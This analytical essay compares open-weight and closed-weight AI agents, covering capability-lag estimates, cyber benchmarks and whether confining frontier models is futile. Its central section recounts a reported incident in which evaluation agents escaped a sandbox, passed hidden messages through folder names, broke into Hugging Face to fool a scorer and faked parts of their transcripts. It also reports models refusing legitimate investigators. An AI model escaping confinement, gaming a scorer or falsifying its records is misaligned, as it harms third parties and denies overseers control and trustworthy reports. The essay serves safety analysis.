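In the best-documented attack by AI agents in 2026, OpenAI's closed-weight models broke into Hugging Face in July, during a test for which OpenAI had switched off their safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), leading Western closed-weight models refused to help Hugging Face reconstruct the attack because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran a Chinese open-weight model, which Punto Informatico identifies as GLM-5.2, on its own machines to work through more than 17,000 log entries. The defenders benefited from the same freedom that worries critics of open weights, because nobody could refuse them the use of the model.

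The evidence that people misuse agents running on open-weight models is weaker. Punto Informatico reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks found a Chinese cybercriminal had used Hermes Agent with a DeepSeek model to look for vulnerable servers and attack them. The agent chose targets and adapted when an attempt failed, doing in minutes what would normally take many hours. None of the reported attempts succeeded.

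We know which model family the attacker used, but not where the model ran. DeepSeek publishes its weights and sells access through its own service, and other companies host its models. If the attacker used DeepSeek's service, DeepSeek could have banned the account, so the case may not be an example of lost control.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which an agent looked for other people's AI services, including models they hosted themselves, and ran on those. This saved its operators the cost of inference, hid their identity and protected them from account bans. Researchers at the security company Symantec captured the agent's full instructions when it tried to use their honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The agent had about 74 tools and permission to take up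 to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval.

The captured instructions are good evidence of what the operators intended, but not of damage, because the honeypot did not carry out the agent's actions. They also don't tie the agent specifically to open weights, since it could use stolen access to commercial models and its instructions included text meant to defeat those models' safeguards. But the case does show that owners can also lose control of a downloaded model by leaving it exposed, since a stranger may then use it at their expense.

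Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. This is evidence of how much one person can direct with a multi-agent scaffold, but we shouldn't count it as an open-weight incident without knowing which models the agents ran on.

Neither the DeepSeek case nor Symantec's establishes that an agent running on downloaded weights caused serious harm, but the record is too incomplete to show that such harm is rare. OpenAI could search its own logs when its agents misbehaved, but no equivalent central record exists for downloaded models. Investigators have to rely on traces that the agent leaves on its targets, or on an attacker's mistake, such as connecting to a decoy. Many attacks leave traces that don't show whether an AI agent was involved, let alone which model it used.

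False claims that an open-weight agent carried out an attack are also hard to rebut, because the model's developer has no logs to check them against. The number of known incidents with open and closed models therefore depends more on who keeps logs and publishes what they find than on which models cause more harm.

### What a test at release can measure

An evaluation measures a model in a particular scaffold, with the tools and budget that the testers gave it. CAISI says its scores on one common software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the prompt, the scaffold and the number of tokens allowed. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt supplied by Z.ai that specified only how to lay out the answer.

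Token budgets matter in the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each model five attempts at each of 70 cybersecurity tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI needs a limit to compare models fairly. But GLM-5.3 used at least 3.5 million tokens per solved task in the software experiment by Dan and colleagues. This shows only that a real user might use more tokens than AISI allowed, not that AISI's limit was too low, because the tasks and perhaps the method of counting differ.

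Testers can't solve the problem by choosing one best scaffold for every test. *SciWorkBench* (2026) compared four models on scientific work in two widely used scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, and neither scaffold was consistently better. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models rank in different scaffolds. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, where a higher number means closer agreement, though the second estimate is very uncertain. The paper recommends testing each model in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change.

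The developer of a hosted model can test it again when a new scaffold appears and restrict the service if the result is worrying. The developer of an open-weight model has to decide once whether to release it, using tests with the scaffolds that exist at the time. It should therefore treat a measured score as closer to a minimum than a maximum of what people will eventually do with the model. CAISI likewise describes its safeguard results for GLM-5.2, which it tested with refusals intact, as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

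It is hard to say how much margin to add. The effects in these experiments range from almost none to 28 points, and no experiment measured a capability that would be dangerous in itself. A developer could narrow the uncertainty by testing, before release, a version of the model with its refusals removed, further training on the task in question and a generous budget. This would show much of what a skilled outsider could do in the first few months, but not what a scaffold written two years later could add.

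Those later gains matter less if newer open-weight models overtake the old one first. K3.1 Pro came less than four months after K3, and most people who want a capable agent will choose a new model over an old one with an elaborate scaffold. But each new release has the same problem, because testers can only try it with the scaffolds available at the time. And if developers stop publishing their best weights, as Alibaba has done, people who want an agent that nobody can withdraw will have a reason to keep improving the last good model they could download.

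## How far do open-weight agents trail closed ones?

When a developer limits what agents can do with its closed-weight model, the limits only bind people who cannot download an equally capable model. They can download one after a *lag*, the time an open-weight model takes to match the closed-weight model's capability. Most estimates of the lag for 2026 fall between two and ten months. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from using different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

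### How to compute a lag

The usual method starts from an open-weight model and looks back. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives it as a formula. If an open-weight model comes out on date *D* with score *S*, then

lag = *D* − *T*,

where *T* is the earliest date on which any closed-weight model had reached a score of at least *S*.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The first publicly available closed-weight model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September. K3.1 Pro was therefore 64 days behind when its weights were published.

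By 3 December the figure had risen to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The first figure is the lag at release, while the 93 days is the age of the best capability that anyone could download on 3 December. That age grows daily until a stronger open-weight model appears, and then it drops.

The lag at release is therefore shorter than the lag on a typical day. If an open-weight model is *L* days behind at release and leads for *g* days, the average lag over that period is *L* + *g*/2. If K3.1 Pro led for 100 days, the average would be 64 + 50 = 114 days.

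The result also depends on which date counts as the release. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Until the weights were published, Moonshot could still ban users or withdraw the model. Raschka uses the date the weights came out, which is the right one for questions about control.

A short lag does not mean that an open-weight model is nearly as good as the best closed one. On 3 December the leading closed-weight model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 against K3.1 Pro's 337. The lag measures how long ago closed models reached the capability that open-weight models have now. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes this from the time open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model. People planning ahead usually want the second number, but nobody can measure it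 until the open-weight models have caught up.

### General capability

Raschka's figures for the lag at release show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo, which became the leading American open-weight model on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind. Ergo makes no difference to people who just want the most capable open-weight model, because K3.1 Pro already scored higher. But an organisation that won't use Chinese models faces a lag of about six months instead of three.

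Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, averages the lag over days instead of releases. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed-weight model was not significantly better than that model. The average lag was four months. Epoch AI had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Both figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

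Epoch recalculates the index many times on resampled benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open-weight models, but reasonable because the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3 that includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months.

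A rough check supports the longer figure. The average gap in 2026 was 8 index points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

Epoch's 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, which corresponds to six to nine months. So open-weight models might have been level with the frontier as recently as four months earlier, but they were probably closer to six or seven months behind.

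*How far behind are open models* finds that the lag also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. It divides each of 17 benchmarks into score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed-weight model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months, which matches Raschka's 130 days. For 2026 the lag is about 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

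Findings on the trend differ. *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and find that the time open-weight models took to match an era's first closed-weight model halved with each new era.

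Both findings could be true. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open-weight models take to match the model that opens an era, and closed-weight models may pull ahead again later in the same era. They argue that the gap moves in cycles, widening when one company finds a new method and narrowing as others learn to copy it. R1 came out when open-weight developers had just learned to copy reasoning models, so a short lag fits their account. But three eras are too few to show that catch-up times will keep halving, especially since Cloutier and colleagues defined the eras in retrospect.

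### Cyber capability

Government institutes and companies have tested open-weight agents most closely on cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months for models released in 2026. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

The lower end comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking weak encryption. The easiest 18 are for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 are for specialists with more than ten years of it. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

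The upper end comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An agent starts with access to the network and must complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

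CAISI also tested GLM-5.2. Its overall result combines 15 benchmarks, and since not every model has taken every test, CAISI uses a statistical model that estimates each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ together. The probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ)),

so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The table compares the resulting lags for GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June 2026, with those from other tests.

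| Test | Closed-weight models at a similar level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

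So even for a single model, the measured lag doubles depending on the test. Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro show a similar spread. AISI found it five months behind on the narrow tasks, while CAISI found it about eight months behind in general capabilities.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with the strongest American models of the day but does not express the gap in months. K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the exercise in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed-weight models completed it in six and seven.

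The institutes also ran ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can from each of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is *arbitrary code execution*, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 never achieved this, but the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, so a model with a short general lag can still be far behind in a dangerous skill.

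That gap may have closed quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, less than a month after the institutes published their assessment of K3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed-weight model from April, did so in 56. By this measure, the lag was between four and five months.

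Other evidence on GLM-5.3 suggests a longer lag. Epoch AI estimates six to seven months. It tracks cyber capability with an index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits, according to its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a harder kind of test, made up of 13 attacks that each had several dependent stages. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular saw closed-weight models begin a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months earlier.

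Anthropic's numbers are not directly comparable with those of the two institutes. Mythos Preview succeeded in 14% of attempts in Anthropic's test, while the best American models reached code execution on almost half the tasks in the institutes' test, so the models, budgets or criteria for success must have differed. Each test is useful only for comparing models that took it under the same conditions. Anthropic also sells closed-weight models, so it has an interest in how people see their open-weight rivals.

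There is much less evidence outside cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites the non-profit SaferAI, which found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cyber tasks. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results.

### Why longer tasks may show a larger gap

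Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. Suppose an attack has 32 equally hard steps and an agent must succeed at every one. An agent that succeeds at 93% of steps will finish about one attack in ten, while an agent that succeeds at 98.7% will finish about two in three. On a test of single steps, the two agents would be less than six percentage points apart. Their completion rates are close to those of K3 and the best closed-weight models, respectively, on the simulated network.

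The calculation only illustrates how a small gap on short tasks can produce a large one on long tasks, because real steps vary in difficulty and an agent can sometimes recover from a mistake. Long tasks also need skills that short ones hardly test, such as keeping to a plan and recognising that an approach has failed. *How far behind are open models* speculates that the large closed-weight developers have more varied training data and more feedback from business customers, which might help with these skills.

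Irregular's earlier tests fit the same pattern. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 did better on limited technical tasks than on multi-stage attacks or open-ended searches for vulnerabilities. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also reports strong results on limited tasks, including some that required K3 to compromise several machines.

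AISI nevertheless treats its simulated-network results as weaker evidence than the results from its narrow tasks. It has far fewer networks than tasks, so the peculiarities of one network can affect the results more. And when an agent stalls, AISI cannot tell from the record whether the agent lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long operation going. A better scaffold might help with the second problem, and others could then narrow the gap between open and closed agents without new weights.

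Open-weight agents do not always trail closed ones. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a private test of ten scenarios in which agents had to find and exploit known vulnerabilities, including one at a large American bank. The open-weight GLM-5.1 outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, which was only two months older. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but because the test was private, developers could not tune their models to it.

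### Sources of error

**Unreleased closed models.** Developers sometimes have a model for months before they release it, and may never release it. Raschka notes that a company may have reached a given score earlier with a private model, which would make the true lag longer than the measured one. Delaying a release shortens the measured lag without shortening the true one.

**Tuning to benchmarks.** An open-weight model may score well on public tests because its developer trained it on similar questions, or on the questions themselves. CAISI's software results for GLM-5.2 show what this could look like:

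| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| PortBench (CAISI's own, not public) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The two benchmarks test different work, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

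Memorisation can mislead testers in a similar way. When Irregular hid vulnerabilities in open-source programs, GLM-5.3 used code memorised from training in about 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined. Irregular has seen closed-weight models do this too, so memorisation inflates scores for both kinds of model, and its effect on the lag is unclear.

**Weak elicitation.** Testers may fail to get the best out of a model. AISI did not look for settings or scaffolds that suited the open-weight models it tested, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. People who run private benchmarks often use outside inference hosts so that their questions do not reach the model's developer, but these hosts sometimes serve a model with subtle faults. *How far behind are open models* acknowledges that such faults could exaggerate the lag on private tests. CAISI checked its own installation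 of GLM-5.2 for such faults by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results.

A low token limit can hide the strength of a model that makes good use of extra tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the tasks the model had failed were rerun with 10 million tokens. The study puts GLM-5, an open-weight model, 5.7 months behind the frontier, but that lag could grow or shrink if every model had the larger budget. AISI checked whether token limits affected its own comparison by repeating its narrow tests with 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones.

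The same number of tokens also costs different amounts with different models. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone with $85 could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model. The extra attempts would not help if the model always stalled at the same step, but a comparison at equal cost would generally favour open-weight models more than AISI's comparison does.

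CAISI's capability tests and the joint test of K3 both measured the American models with their filters switched off. This is the right way to find out what the models can do, but ordinary customers get them with the filters on. For a task that those filters block, a downloaded model could be more useful than a stronger hosted one.

Unreleased models and tuning to public benchmarks make the measured lag too short, while weak elicitation and faulty hosting make it too long. The largest effect measured so far is the difference between public and private benchmarks, which is a reason to doubt the shortest estimates more than the longest.

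### What could widen or narrow the lag

Limited access to chips is one reason to expect a wider lag. Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, and US export controls restrict which AI chips Chinese companies can buy. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-5, about eleven times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure as speculative. Yet K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months later. Later developers can evidently reach a given level with much less computing power than the first to get there, so a chip shortage slows them down but doesn't stop them.

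Part of the explanation is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Cloutier and colleagues list it among the reasons new methods do not stay secret for long. Closed-weight developers can make distillation harder by banning accounts that collect outputs in bulk or by showing customers less of a model's reasoning. If these defences worked well, the lag would probably grow, but open-weight developers would still have their own improvements. People have alleged that GLM-5.1 was a distilled copy of Opus 4.6, yet it beat Opus 4.6 in the private security test, which a mere copy would be unlikely to do.

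Further training can also produce large gains quickly. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that every improvement came from later training. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2. A developer that can improve this much without a new base model needs less time, and probably fewer chips, to respond to an advance by a closed-weight competitor.

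Both open-weight and closed-weight developers affect the lag when they delay or withhold models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Two weeks add little to a lag of several months. The lag could grow much more if the other leading open-weight developers followed Alibaba and stopped publishing their most capable models. When a closed-weight developer pauses training, as OpenAI did in September, its open-weight competitors get time to catch up. The effect of holding back a finished closed-weight model is less certain, because those competitors also can't copy its outputs.

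It is also unclear whether open-weight models take longer to match a sudden advance than steady progress. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months compares them with closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat them. Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 suggests that this open-weight model repeated the jump in exploit development within five months. In Irregular's test of long attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios, which is a sign of progress but does not show that it had caught up with the April models.

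## Does confining frontier models still matter if an unconfined equivalent follows within months?

Suppose that a developer keeps its best model behind its own service, blocks the internet for risky work and requires a person to approve dangerous actions. A few months later somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model, and anyone can run it without these limits. The developer's caution may then seem pointless. This *futility argument* has five premises:

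1. Within months of a closed-weight model, people can download an open-weight model of equal capability.
2. Anyone who downloads it can give it any affordance they like, and nobody can take the model or the affordance back.
3. Some of these people will grant exactly the affordances that the closed-weight developer withheld.
4. The danger depends on whether such an agent runs unconfined anywhere, not on who runs it.
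5. Confinement costs the developer customers and slows its research.

The conclusion is that confinement costs the developer a lot and prevents little.

The first premise is roughly right for general capability, though open-weight models may take longer to match particular dangerous skills. The second follows from how open weights work. The third is hard to doubt, since in 2023 an anonymous developer gave an early agent, ChaosGPT, the goal of destroying humanity. (It got nowhere.)

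The fourth premise is the weak one because it is true of some harms and false of others. Suppose ten organisations run powerful agents, and each has an independent 10% chance of a serious accident each year. They will average one accident a year between them. If one organisation confines its agents perfectly, the average falls to 0.9, so a tenth of the harm disappears. But the chance of at least one accident falls only from 65% to 61%.

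These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the argument is strong when a single accident could cause an irreversible catastrophe. One careful organisation among many careless ones then makes only a small difference to whether the catastrophe happens, though a reduction of four percentage points would still matter a great deal. If the damage from separate accidents adds up, preventing one avoids all the damage it would have caused. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 caused this second kind of damage.

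### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a given vulnerability in software and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked on isolated virtual computers that could include a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages, depending on the task. The computers had no direct internet access. Packages came from Artifactory, a storage service that OpenAI hosted internally and that could fetch files from outside. OpenAI had switched off the filters it uses for customers to measure what the models could do without them. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its products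 allow. It did not intend the agents to communicate with one another.

OpenAI had withheld communication and internet access from the agents, but they gained both. On 8 July, agents began leaving one another messages in the names of folders they created in Artifactory. On 9 July, one agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then reached the internet by exploiting Artifactory.

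On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, another agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal secret files when they processed it. Agents then found a way to run commands on those servers and installed a script that checked a public dataset for new instructions every five seconds. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one server process to having administrator-level access across several *clusters* (groups of machines managed together). In all, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

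OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They already knew how to produce the flag for any task, but had concluded that the scorer would check how they got it. Most of the attack seems to have been an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

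Some of the agents had learned limits in training, but they did not reliably follow them. In the reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent called the attack "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Another paused because it had no authority to attack a real company, then carried on when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An agent without internet access would have done Hugging Face no harm, whether or not it chose to attack.

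OpenAI's power to stop its agents did not help Hugging Face in time. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, removed the agents and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, when agents were already attacking its research network and had gained administrator access to a cluster there. Some gained that access with key material that earlier agents, running on a different model, had left in Artifactory.

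OpenAI then stopped the evaluations, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and at first denied these research workloads all outbound network access. By 23 July it had shut down all known work on the research model's family and locked away the weights. Two days later it stopped training and inference for the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version. OpenAI could take these steps because it held the copies of the model.

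### Who could stop the same agents on open weights?

If a company downloaded an equally capable open-weight model, ran the same test on rented machines and made the same mistakes, the model's developer would probably learn of the attack from the news.

The company could take most of the steps that OpenAI took, if it noticed the problem. But OpenAI has a security team and monitoring systems, and its agents still had internet access for about ten days before the alert that led it to act. A smaller company might take longer. It could delete its own copy of the model, but that would not protect another company running the same test the following week. When OpenAI locked away its research model, no other organisation was known to be running a copy.

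If the operator wanted the attack to happen, other people would have to stop it. A cloud company could switch off the rented machines once somebody had traced the attack to them. Tracing was relatively easy in July. OpenAI found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own records. A criminal would try not to leave such an address behind. The July agents also relayed requests and results through other services, including a website that takes screenshots and a customer's application at the cloud company Modal. The people running each service could have blocked its part of the route, but none of them could see the whole attack.

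The target of an attack can defend itself whatever model the agents run on. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not know whether the attacker was using a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. It had still closed the flaws, replaced the credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. These steps removed the agents from its systems but could not stop them from looking for another way in or another target. If the agents run on an open-weight model, this might be all anyone can do until investigators find the operator.

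### The laboratory's own agents

GLM-5.2 had been available for download for three weeks when the attack began, and on some tests its cyber capability was about four months behind the frontier. Its release made no difference to what OpenAI's agents did, and Hugging Face would have avoided this intrusion if OpenAI had confined them properly. A developer can prevent accidents by its own agents whatever its competitors publish, so the argument that confinement is futile fails in its general form.

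Some evidence suggests that fairly ordinary measures would have helped. OpenAI later found that the software and standing instructions it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100. It also estimated that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These are OpenAI's own findings, and it already knew what to look for, so the measures might work less well against a new kind of failure.

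Confinement also has to work, and in July it failed. OpenAI's sandbox failed at the service it had left reachable so that agents could install packages. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that Claude models had hacked into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, beginning in April. A machine with no network connection would be much safer, but it could not run tasks that need a browser or new software. A developer who wants to test agents on realistic work has to accept some of this risk or build several independent barriers.

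The fifth premise of the futility argument also looks weaker in this light. Customers never used the research model, so OpenAI would not have lost any by confining it more tightly. The extra engineering work and lost research time would have been a real burden, and OpenAI says its response to the incident significantly delayed its frontier research. But the risk of losing customers to an open-weight model cannot justify a loose internal sandbox.

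A laboratory's agents can also reach systems and computing resources that agents with equally capable models elsewhere cannot. During the July incident, agents obtained login tokens for the service where OpenAI stores its cloud secrets, and they could pool the computing resources of more than a thousand separate test runs. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models to investigate what the agents had done, which gives some idea of the incident's scale.

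Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that developers increasingly use their internal models to write the code for new models and to monitor them. A faulty or hostile agent in that position could alter experiments or hide inconvenient results, which would affect models that millions of people later use. Someone who downloaded the same weights could not give an agent that position. Their agent might have other dangerous access, for example to a hospital's network, and many agents with modest access could together do more harm than one laboratory's agents. But confining the laboratory's agents would still prevent the harm that only those agents could cause.

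By the time an open-weight model matches a developer's current model, the developer is usually testing a stronger one. So for most of the time that the leading laboratories' internal agents are the most capable in existence, they have no open-weight equivalent. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, relaying an Axios report based on unnamed sources, says that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic are still looking for ways to contain their unreleased models.

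### Failures as warnings

If dangerous behaviour appears first in a closed laboratory, other people may have time to prepare before it appears in agents that nobody can recall. The July incident led to some useful preparation. OpenAI reported the flaws in Artifactory to its maker, JFrog, and helped test the fixes. Hugging Face closed the flaws in how it processed datasets. An attacker with an open-weight agent can no longer use those flaws against anyone who has installed the fixes.

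The records also showed what had gone wrong. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also used the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer. The lesson for anyone running persistent agents, on open or closed weights, is to give them an acceptable way to stop when a task seems impossible.

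Wijk and colleagues could study about 1,300 full transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, because one company held them. An attack by open-weight agents might leave only the victim's logs. Hugging Face, the victim of the attack they studied, inferred the agents' purpose less accurately than they did. Its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat but links it to the reference solutions Hugging Face might hold, while the transcripts pointed mainly to the scorer.

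Even so, a warning is only useful if somebody acts on it, and laboratories may have the best evidence of a new danger without recognising it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs or failed to act on them. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the research network, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The public first heard of the attack from Hugging Face, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate its own agents.

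The evidence could also become less reliable. The agents tried to falsify their own transcripts to fool the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small fakes that made it look as if an agent had run one command when it had run another. The three researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

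People also disagree about what danger the incident revealed. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, objected to talk of "rogue" models. She attributed the behaviour to a faulty reward on a task that the models had been told to do and given the necessary access for. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* likewise finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though it accepts that such tools can do terrible damage.

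Confinement works the same way under either reading, since a blocked connection stops an agent whatever caused it to try. But the reading affects how people prepare. People who see only a badly configured sandbox will conclude that OpenAI should fix it, while those who expect many less careful operators to run similar agents will conclude that hospitals, banks and software companies need better defences too. OpenAI agrees that these defences are needed, and expects attackers to refine such groups of agents and use them deliberately.

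### The case that the greater risk lies outside the laboratories

Some people who work on AI safety think loss of control is mainly a problem for the leading laboratories. They expect these laboratories to stay ahead, and therefore to encounter each danger first and report it. They expect governments and other developers to then keep equally dangerous models from being published.

Critics answer that every step of this plan could fail. Laboratories compete with one another and may keep embarrassing findings private. Researchers have no agreed standard for what counts as a serious loss of control, so a report might lead to argument instead of action. Other developers may publish their weights anyway, and one such release is enough to make the capability available to everyone. Governments would have to agree on restrictions and enforce them worldwide before open-weight models catch up. Even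 then, weights could leak. The critics conclude that the risk outside laboratories is at least as severe as the risk inside them and much harder to reduce, because most methods for controlling AI depend on an operator who wants to use them.

Events in 2026 support much but not all of this. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed serious failures, though OpenAI did so only after its victim had gone public. Developers kept publishing capable open-weight models. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and that the model refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the cybersecurity test.

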